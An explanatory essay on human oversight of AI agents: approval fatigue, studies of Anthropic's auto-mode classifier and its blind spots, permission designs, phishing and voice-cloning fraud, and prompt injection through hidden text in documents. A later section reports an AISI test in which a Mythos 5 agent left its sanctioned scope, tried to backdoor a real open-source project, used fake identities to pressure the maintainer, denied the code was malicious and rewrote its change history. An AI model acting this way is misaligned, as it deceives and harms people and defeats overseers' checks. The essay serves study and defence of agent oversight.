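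Approval fatigue occurs when people approve requests without examining them because they have received so many. Habituation contributes to it, but people also deliberately stop reading requests because reading them all would take all day. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that answering prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

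Automation bias is different from approval fatigue. A programmer shows automation bias when they read a request to delete a database, think it looks wrong, and approve it because they believe the agent probably knows best. This can happen on the first request of the day. Approval fatigue is clicking "yes" on the sixtieth request without reading it, which even a programmer who distrusts the agent might do. Fewer prompts would help with approval fatigue, but a programmer with automation bias needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

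A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but if 99 requests in 100 were harmless, a perfect approver would approve 99% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two figures measure different kinds of decisions.

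A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched off either these checks or the prompts for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents. Some of the users in those 80 incidents had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

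### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

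The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only 6 of the commands that testers had blocked.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the figure was about 5%. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been less careful from the start.

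Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failure, because testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through even early on. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes", failed to understand the commands, or correctly decided that nothing in a test environment could hurt anyone. The lack of real danger also weakened laboratory studies of browser warnings.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and it promotes auto mode for leaving its newest models working for hours. Using clearly dangerous commands probably favored the classifier, which has more than twenty rules about what to block. Anthropic reported the 89% but no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment, so readers can't compare how often each side blocked safe commands.

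Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant anything at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

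### Yan's simulated day

Ting Yan ran a smaller experiment in the same month with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let some actions through and asked the person about the rest. People in the third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

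| | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules blocked the least, even though people write them calmly and before the agent is waiting for an answer. After statistical adjustment, they trailed approving each action by 20 points and automated review by 14.5 points, although the second difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the first 94 participants alone gave a similar result.

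Participants left most decisions until the agent asked, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Every action involving private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything the tasks required. But participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and "never" rules for other kinds of action blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

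The people who wrote rules were also more lenient when asked, which is harder to explain. They approved 67% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Part of the gap may exist because the strictest rule-writers had already chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But 31 of the 35 rule-writers were asked about $12 travel insurance, and 61% of those asked bought it, compared with 35% of the people who were asked about every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment didn't test this, though people in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

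The automated reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three actions that the tasks required. People then approved 46% of the overreach. If the reviewer had blocked the actions it flagged, as auto mode normally does, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three useful actions.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

People who had to approve every action in Yan's experiment stopped 60% of overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the gap. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a rule the user had set.

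In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent later asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

A quarter of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another quarter saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a sentence stating the combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

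| Experiment | Requests per person | Harmful or overreaching | What the person saw | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, over 50 for some | 1 | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 6 | A short description | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 12 | 6 | The restriction, history and effect | 76% |
| Yan, approving each action | 18 | 7 | A plain-language description | 60% |

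The two smaller experiments had far fewer prompts than Anthropic's longest sessions. This difference can explain only a little, since even testers who met the dangerous command early stopped it in just 17% of cases.

The wording of an approval request matters more. Yan's participants read the assistant's proposed action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers read commands. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence instead of listing the same facts in order raised the share of actions people stopped from 67.5% to 76%, but that difference could be due to chance.

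Priming probably helped as well. Before starting, Yan's participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do without asking, which made them think about limits. Anthropic's testers had no hint that permissions were the focus.

Participants in the two smaller experiments also had nothing to do but judge requests, while in Anthropic's experiment the requests interrupted other work. A third to a half of the requests in the smaller experiments were bad, compared with one per session in Anthropic's. People often miss rare targets even when searching for them is their only task.

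Even with a conventional prompt, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stopped three times as large a share of bad requests as Anthropic's testers did. That suggests the task and the rarity of bad requests matter at least as much as the prompt's wording, although the requests and the people also differed. The experiments measured somewhat different abilities too, because recognising a dangerous command takes technical knowledge, while anyone can decide that they don't want a lounge pass. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let Yan's assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as overreach, but many of them may have been glad of the call.

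Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the one that showed the consequences. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would spend about 28 minutes on them instead of 14. They would also stop more harmless requests; in this experiment, the share was 14% rather than 8%.

### What reviewers look at

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About a third checked which file a request named, and a quarter looked mainly at the command or title. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so their real habits are probably worse.

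These people do divide their attention sensibly. Three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. This approach fails when a dangerous request looks routine. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows only the script's name, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 incidents partly to prompts that showed a command rather than its effect on the user's files.

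Many developers check an agent's plan and results rather than each action. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They agreed a plan with it beforehand, then checked the test results and skimmed the changes afterwards. Some still read every line of code that other people would depend on. But when developers knew little about the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit".

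Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them oversee it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent that logs its steps. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. One participant believed a log entry that listed three items in a shopping basket, although the basket on the screen held two.

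Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. The confidence is still worrying, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a reasonable process can produce a wrong answer. Reviewers therefore need to check the result against something the agent didn't write, such as the actual basket.

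### Should people stop approving routine actions?

The case for taking people out of routine approval goes like this:

1. People catch few dangerous actions.
2. Automated checks catch more.
3. Those checks have no serious blind spots of their own.
4. The attention that people save goes to decisions that matter more.

If all four are true, asking people to approve every command wastes their time and makes them less safe.

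**People catch few dangerous actions** when technical prompts interrupt other work, as in Anthropic's study. In the other two experiments, people who had few requests to judge and nothing else to do caught 45% to 76% of dangerous actions. The premise describes a badly designed job more than a fixed human limit. But fixing the job mostly means sending people fewer requests, which is the argument's recommendation.

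On the present evidence, automated checks catch more dangerous actions than distracted people do. They caught 89% in the comparison with testers. Anthropic also reports that when Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic dangerous actions, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from another company, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Willison (2026) hoped that this was right but wanted more independent confirmation.

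The weakest premise is that there are **no serious blind spots**. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program) without saying whether that includes the copies colleagues use. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

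Part of the reason was that 37% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never examines. Agents that couldn't find the usual command for a job often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, so it may do better now. Its mistakes about consent will be harder to fix. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

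*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that no model can solve agent security alone, because the missing information is in the user's head. It also found that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined asked for approval while the agent worked, and that none relied on a model to infer what the user intended. That count dates from April 2026, before Anthropic changed its default, so it is now weak evidence about where the industry is going. The argument about missing information still holds, but it supports asking users a question or two about what they meant rather than asking them to approve every command.

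People and automated checks can also both miss harm that isn't visible in the command itself. The same command to clean and rebuild a program might delete only temporary files in one project but all the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what "clean" does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 72% of the tasks with no approval step and in 63% with auto mode, although their version of auto mode used another company's model as the classifier. A person who read only the command would have been no more likely to catch the harm.

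People may plausibly put the saved attention to better use, but none of these studies measured whether they do. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so some of the saved time probably goes into producing more work, which someone then has to review. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues already complained about the volume of code.

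Letting a classifier approve an agent's actions makes sense for a programmer who would otherwise click through dozens of prompts while working on files that are easy to restore. The argument for it fails when actions are irreversible or instructions are ambiguous, because a missed problem does the most harm there and the user may have information the classifier lacks. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, calling auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

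### Designs that ask less of the approver

An agent that can do little damage needs few approvals. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Several of the designs that would help most take effect before anyone sees an approval prompt.

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, lets an agent run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or the internet. If the agent deletes everything inside, the user loses only a copy. Sandboxes are hard to maintain because each new tool needs configuring and many tasks need the internet. Users can allow access to a few approved sites, but data can also leave through each of those connections.

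Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account, but auto mode caught the mismatch. If the agent's own credentials had been unable to grant that role, the attempt would have failed without anyone having to catch it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records a simpler limit on Claude Code, which can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders.

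Such limits tend to loosen over time, because every click on "always allow" gives the agent more permissions and few products later remove them. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to settings that let the agent change live data during development.

**Undo** works well for files, since a user can restore a deleted folder from a snapshot, but badly for anything that leaves the computer, such as a password that an agent has sent to a stranger. It also depends on someone noticing the damage. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left it to reverse any mistakes. In 36 of the 102 tasks with hidden damage, the agent reversed nothing, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

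Their own system, Caper, makes the decision before the changes become permanent. It takes a snapshot, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives a separate model a short report of which files changed and which connections the command attempted. If that model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot. With Caper, harm fell to 8% of the tasks, and the system blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. The check took about three seconds per command. A malicious program could still detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions, but neither of their benchmarks tested this. For reversible actions, Yan suggests the simpler approach of giving the user a short countdown in which to cancel, or a chance to undo the action afterwards.

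**Plan review** replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one, in terms the user understands. A person who reads "move the customer records to the new database, then delete the old one" can object to the deletion before any work starts. They wouldn't get this overview from approving each step separately. But approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it, so plan review is much safer if software also enforces limits drawn from the plan, for example by refusing any deletion that isn't in the plan.

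Finally, a system can reserve prompts for actions that are both harmful and hard to reverse. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, one of which is dangerous, and only 10 can't be undone, including the dangerous one. If the system asks about all 200, the approver is looking for one bad request in 200. If it asks about the 10, the approver is looking for one in 10 and has time to read each of them. Research on rare targets suggests that the catch rate would rise for both reasons. (These numbers are invented.)

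The software then has to sort actions correctly. Yan tested a model that read the descriptions of 120 software tools and decided what each could do. When Yan simulated a user who had forbidden a type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that did it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The extra interruptions are worthwhile as long as the prompts stay few enough for someone to read.

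## Deception aimed at the person

A confused agent that proposes a bad command usually doesn't disguise it, so an approver who reads carefully has a fair chance of seeing the problem. But a deceiver controls part of what the approver sees, and careful reading can make a well-made lie more convincing.

The deception can come from three sources. An outsider can lie to the person directly, for example in an email that imitates the payroll department. In agent-mediated deception, an outsider corrupts an AI agent, often through a document or web page that the agent reads, so that it misleads the user who trusts it. Finally, an agent can deceive or pressure someone without an attacker's involvement, because that person is an obstacle to completing its task.

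### AI-written phishing and cloned voices

Language models have made tailored phishing easier to do at scale. In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. About 12% clicked the link in a generic email, and 54% clicked in one that human experts tailored to them. A model working by itself to research and write the emails also got 54% to click, and light human editing raised this only to 56%. These figures are rough because each group had only about 25 people, and the models are now two years old. Matching the experts still matters because a program can research thousands of people in a day, while an expert can research only a few.

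Voices and faces are no longer good evidence of identity. Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. A 2024 review of 56 papers by Diel and colleagues found that people told faked media from real with an average accuracy of 56%, which was not reliably better than guessing. People in these experiments knew that some of the clips were fake, whereas somebody who answers a call from their boss isn't looking for a fake.

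The best-documented fraud of this kind hit the engineering company Arup. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

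The employee spotted the first lie, but a more convincing one overcame their suspicion. Advice to look out for odd emails would not have helped, because the employee was already doing so.

It is hard to say how common such frauds are. The FBI counted about $2.8 billion in reported losses in 2024 from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate colleagues or suppliers to redirect payments, but victims often can't tell whether the criminals used AI.

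### What phishing training achieves

Most large employers respond to phishing by training people to recognise it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise. The lesson was either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

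Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password led 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about vacation policy led 30.8% to click. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. How recently they had taken the required annual security course made no measurable difference.

An attacker may need only one click. The least effective of these emails had a 1.8% click rate. If 100 people receive it and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84%. For the more effective emails, lowering the click rate by a percentage point or two hardly changes the chance that someone clicks.

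This is partly because people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The training also reached few people at a time, because only those who clicked saw a lesson, and many who avoided one email fell for a later one.

People who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later than people who left theirs unfinished. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. But people who finished the static lessons did no better than those who didn't, so the interactive exercises may have taught something. A hospital could try to make everyone complete the interactive lessons, but nobody knows whether they would help people who have to be forced to finish.

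The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks rather than stolen passwords, but its results fit those of the other large experiments reasonably well. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of another company for 15 months and found no benefit from similar lessons and some sign of harm. They also found that employees' reports of suspicious emails helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly.

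That suggests a better role for users, which is to report suspicious messages. A company that relies on nobody clicking is only as safe as its least careful recipient, just as Varian's city wall is only as strong as its lowest point. If even one recipient in a hundred reports the message, that can be enough, provided that the security team acts before too many others have clicked. Training people to report quickly, and making it easy, is probably more useful than trying again to stop all 20,000 people from ever making a mistake.

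### When a trusted agent carries the lie

Agent-mediated deception removes most of the signs that phishing training teaches people to look for. Suppose a manager asks an agent to rank job applicants, and one CV contains hidden text telling the agent to favour that applicant. The attacker never contacts the manager. The manager gets the ranking they asked for from a tool they chose, with no strange sender or web address to arouse suspicion.

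Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that delegation also changes what people check. People who receive an unsolicited email wonder whether it is safe, but once they have handed over a task, they mostly want to know whether it is finished.

They tested this with HAT-Lab, a platform that imitates ordinary work with an agent. The 303 participants, most of them frequent users of AI, each did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email. The researchers had planted an attack in every task. Some participants saw only a static notice about risks at the start. Others saw a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies. The rest got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. The table shows how often people noticed anything wrong.

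| Protection | Everyone | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Even when an alert stopped people at the suspicious output, they reported nothing unusual three quarters of the time. Only 2.7% of people with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert could describe the problem correctly.

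The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the detection rate from 6% to 40% for cover letters, which people could check by reading, and from 10% to 50% for web searches. For travel bookings, it raised the rate only from 8% to 15%. In that task the corrupted agent had inflated a competitor's price, and someone who didn't look up the fare elsewhere had little chance of finding out. Li and colleagues describe the misses as failures of thinking, which seems harsh when the screen showed people so little evidence.

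They also emphasize that technical professionals did worse, which they attribute to professionals judging the quality of an agent's work while taking its process for granted. In one task, where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed anything, while 8.1% of the others did. But the overall gaps are only three or four points, and one of the professional groups had just 21 people, so chance could account for the gaps. A safer conclusion is that technical knowledge gave no visible protection.

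More worryingly, many people who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack came away trusting AI systems more than before. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety", apparently taking it as proof that something was protecting them. Failed warnings usually have no effect, but these may have left some people worse off.

Several weaknesses in the study make the exact percentages unreliable. People counted as "noticing" if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual, and an alert might prompt that answer from someone who had seen nothing wrong. Noticing is also different from rejecting the agent's work, which matters more. Because every task contained an attack, nobody can tell how often the alerts would make people distrust sound output.

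The reported group sizes are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues describe three random groups of about 100, but their tables show 183 people with the static notice and 60 with each of the other protections. Their overall rate of 14.1% matches the group sizes in the tables. If they recruited the larger group separately, differences between the people could explain part of the improvement. The difference between 20% and 25% could easily be chance in any case. They present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but they also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the percentages in the table are probably shares of tasks. The static notice did badly however these figures are interpreted.

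More than 90% of the people who noticed an attack with the help of a reminder or alert said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a kind of flight simulator, in which people learn from harmless attacks. The hospital trained its staff in a very similar way, following each harmless attack immediately with a lesson, but clicks fell by less than two percentage points. A simulator for agents might work better if people took it seriously, but people saying they will be more cautious is weak evidence that it would.

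### An agent that pressed a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered in July 2026 that an agent had been deceiving real people without anyone telling it to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in a single chain of activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

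In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project because it had wrongly concluded that this would get it into the simulated network. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had no connection with the test. The agent researched the people who ran the project, created fake identities and used them to press for approval.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that this lasted 34 hours and that the harmful code came with a working bug fix. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second account to vouch for the first. The maintainer rejected the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the bystander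 as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused any real harm.

Anyone who thinks people are the weak point can cite this incident. When the agent faced a hard task, it tried to persuade a person, and there was no technical barrier behind that person. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance".

Yet a stranger read the code, and the maintainer refused it despite a day and a half of pressure from invented supporters. They had advantages that the participants in HAT-Lab lacked. The code was public, so they could examine it directly instead of relying on the agent's description. Nothing would happen until the maintainer agreed, and a maintainer can leave a stranger's proposal waiting indefinitely. The student also had no stake in finishing the job.

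One refusal doesn't establish a catch rate. Reviewers do let things through: a maintainer of Anaconda, a Linux installer, merged a change from another AI agent that claimed to fix a boot failure but apparently did something unrelated. Persistence also favours the agent. The one in AISI's test replaced its harmful code twice after people objected. If a reviewer catches 90% of such attempts and each is independent, the chance of catching three in a row is 73%, and ten in a row 35%. In practice a reviewer who has caught one attempt will distrust the sender, which is why an unlimited supply of fresh identities is so useful to an attacker. (The 90% is invented.)

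AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that well-trained models needed that instruction. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why the model had acted this way. The accompanying paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes replaying the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Editing its notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian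 Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

Models differ a good deal in this respect. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Newer models are not always better behaved. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

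These results all come from tests, and AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside them. But the results do show that telling a model who might get hurt isn't a dependable safeguard. Maintainers of small projects can't control which models contact them or what filters those models run with, so these maintainers need protections of their own.

### Protections that don't depend on spotting the lie

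The most effective of these protections is a sign-in key bound to the real website, held on a small hardware device or stored as a passkey on a phone or computer. When someone registers, the device creates a pair of matching keys, gives the website the public one and keeps the private one. At each sign-in, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key only if the request comes from the web address where the person registered. An imitation of the site has a different address, so the device has no key for it, and even a user who is completely fooled cannot give the imitation a usable signature.

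One-time codes sent by text message lack this protection, because a person who is fooled will type the code into the fake site, and the attacker can use it on the real one seconds later. Google researchers reported in 2019 that text-message codes blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks on its users but only 76% of targeted ones. Security keys blocked every attack of both kinds. In 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received messages linking to a fake sign-in page, and three of them entered their passwords. The attackers couldn't get in, because Cloudflare required security keys. A very similar attack breached the communications company Twilio that summer.

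Keys protect only the sign-in step. An attacker can phone the help desk, claim to have lost the key and ask for a reset, or steer the user towards a weaker backup method. The Arup employee used legitimate access to make the transfers, so a key would not have prevented them. A key also does not help when a corrupted agent is already signed in to the user's accounts.

For payments, the equivalent protection is a call-back. The employee ends the conversation and rings the supposed sender on a number taken from the company's own records, not from the request. A cloned voice is then useless unless the attacker also controls the real telephone line. Evidence for call-backs comes mostly from single cases, so their benefit is hard to quantify. Contacting head office exposed the Arup fraud, but only after the money had been sent.

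Call-backs are weak because people skip them. Fraudsters ask for speed and secrecy because both discourage checking, and few junior employees like calling an executive to check that a request really came from them. A company can require the call for every payment above a certain amount to a new account, so that employees don't seem distrustful for making it. The employee should look up the number themselves, since a corrupted agent could supply a false one.

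A payment delay gives people time to make that call. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. FBI figures suggest that time matters. In 2024, its recovery team tried to stop transfers in roughly 3,000 cases that victims had reported soon enough for an attempt to be worthwhile, and banks froze about two thirds of the money. A delay only helps if someone uses it to check, and it also holds up legitimate payments, so it makes most sense for large sums going to unfamiliar accounts. Arup's 15 transfers to five accounts would have offered many chances to apply such a rule.

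Two-person approval can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the second person sees. Suppose each of two approvers would catch 60% of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. If both watch the same fake video call and react to it in the same way, the figure stays at 60%. It can even fall, if each assumes that the other has checked. (These rates are also invented.)

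In AISI's incident, the agent used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, faking two-person approval. Organisations should therefore also require the second approval to come from someone whose identity they have already established and whom the requester can't choose. Software can enforce this for formal approvals, but it can't stop invented supporters from wearing down the approvers.

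Approvers also need information that the requester doesn't control. In *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, Neely (2026) draws this lesson from the AISI incident, arguing that an approval is only as good as the information the approver sees. Neely didn't measure this effect, but the experimental findings are consistent with the argument. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stopped more bad requests when they saw each action's history and consequences, and HAT-Lab's alerts worked best where people could easily check the output themselves.

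Which information counts as independent depends on the task. For a payment, it might be the bank's record of who owns the account, and for a ranking of job applicants, the CVs with any hidden text made visible. This information has to reach the approver without passing through the agent, because a corrupted agent can also corrupt its summary of the evidence. The approver also has to be able to understand it. Someone who can't read code still has to rely on whoever sounds most convincing, even when shown the full code of a proposed change.

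## People who share space with robots and driverless vehicles

A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi can't reject it the way a software maintainer can reject a stranger's code. The pedestrian has no training, can't tell what the car's sensors have detected and has no button to stop it. A worker beside a factory robot usually has some training and an emergency stop, but the arm may hit them before they can reach the button. Bystanders can still help by being careful, but the companies that build and run these machines can't count on that, so they have to provide most of the protection.

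### Fences, stops and distances

The oldest protection is a fence whose gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. If the robot takes a while to stop, a lock also holds the gate shut until it has. Closing the gate should not restart the robot. Someone has to press a reset button outside the fence, from where they can see that nobody is still inside. Before a repair, workers are also supposed to follow a procedure called lockout, in which they cut the power and put their own padlock on the power switch so that a colleague can't turn the machine on while they are in it.

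A factory may use a light curtain where people often need to reach in. This is a row of light beams that stops the robot when anything crosses it. Light curtains and interlocks both rely on a safety-rated stop, one designed to work even if a component fails. Some stops cut the power immediately. Others brake the robot before cutting the power, or keep the motors powered to hold it still while a monitor checks that it isn't moving. The last kind lets the robot resume quickly once the person leaves, so workers have less reason to avoid triggering the stop.

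Speed and separation monitoring can do without the fence. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance falls below a minimum. The minimum comes from ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's 2016 specification for robots that work near people. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

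In the example below, the reaction time of 0.1 seconds and stopping time of 0.43 seconds come from the robot in that paper. The robot's speed of 1 metre per second and the last three values are invented.

| Term | What it covers | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops: 1.6 m/s × (0.1 + 0.43) s | 0.85 |
| *S*ᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake: 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 |
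| *S*ₛ | How far it moves while braking, at half its starting speed on average: 0.5 m/s × 0.43 s | 0.22 |
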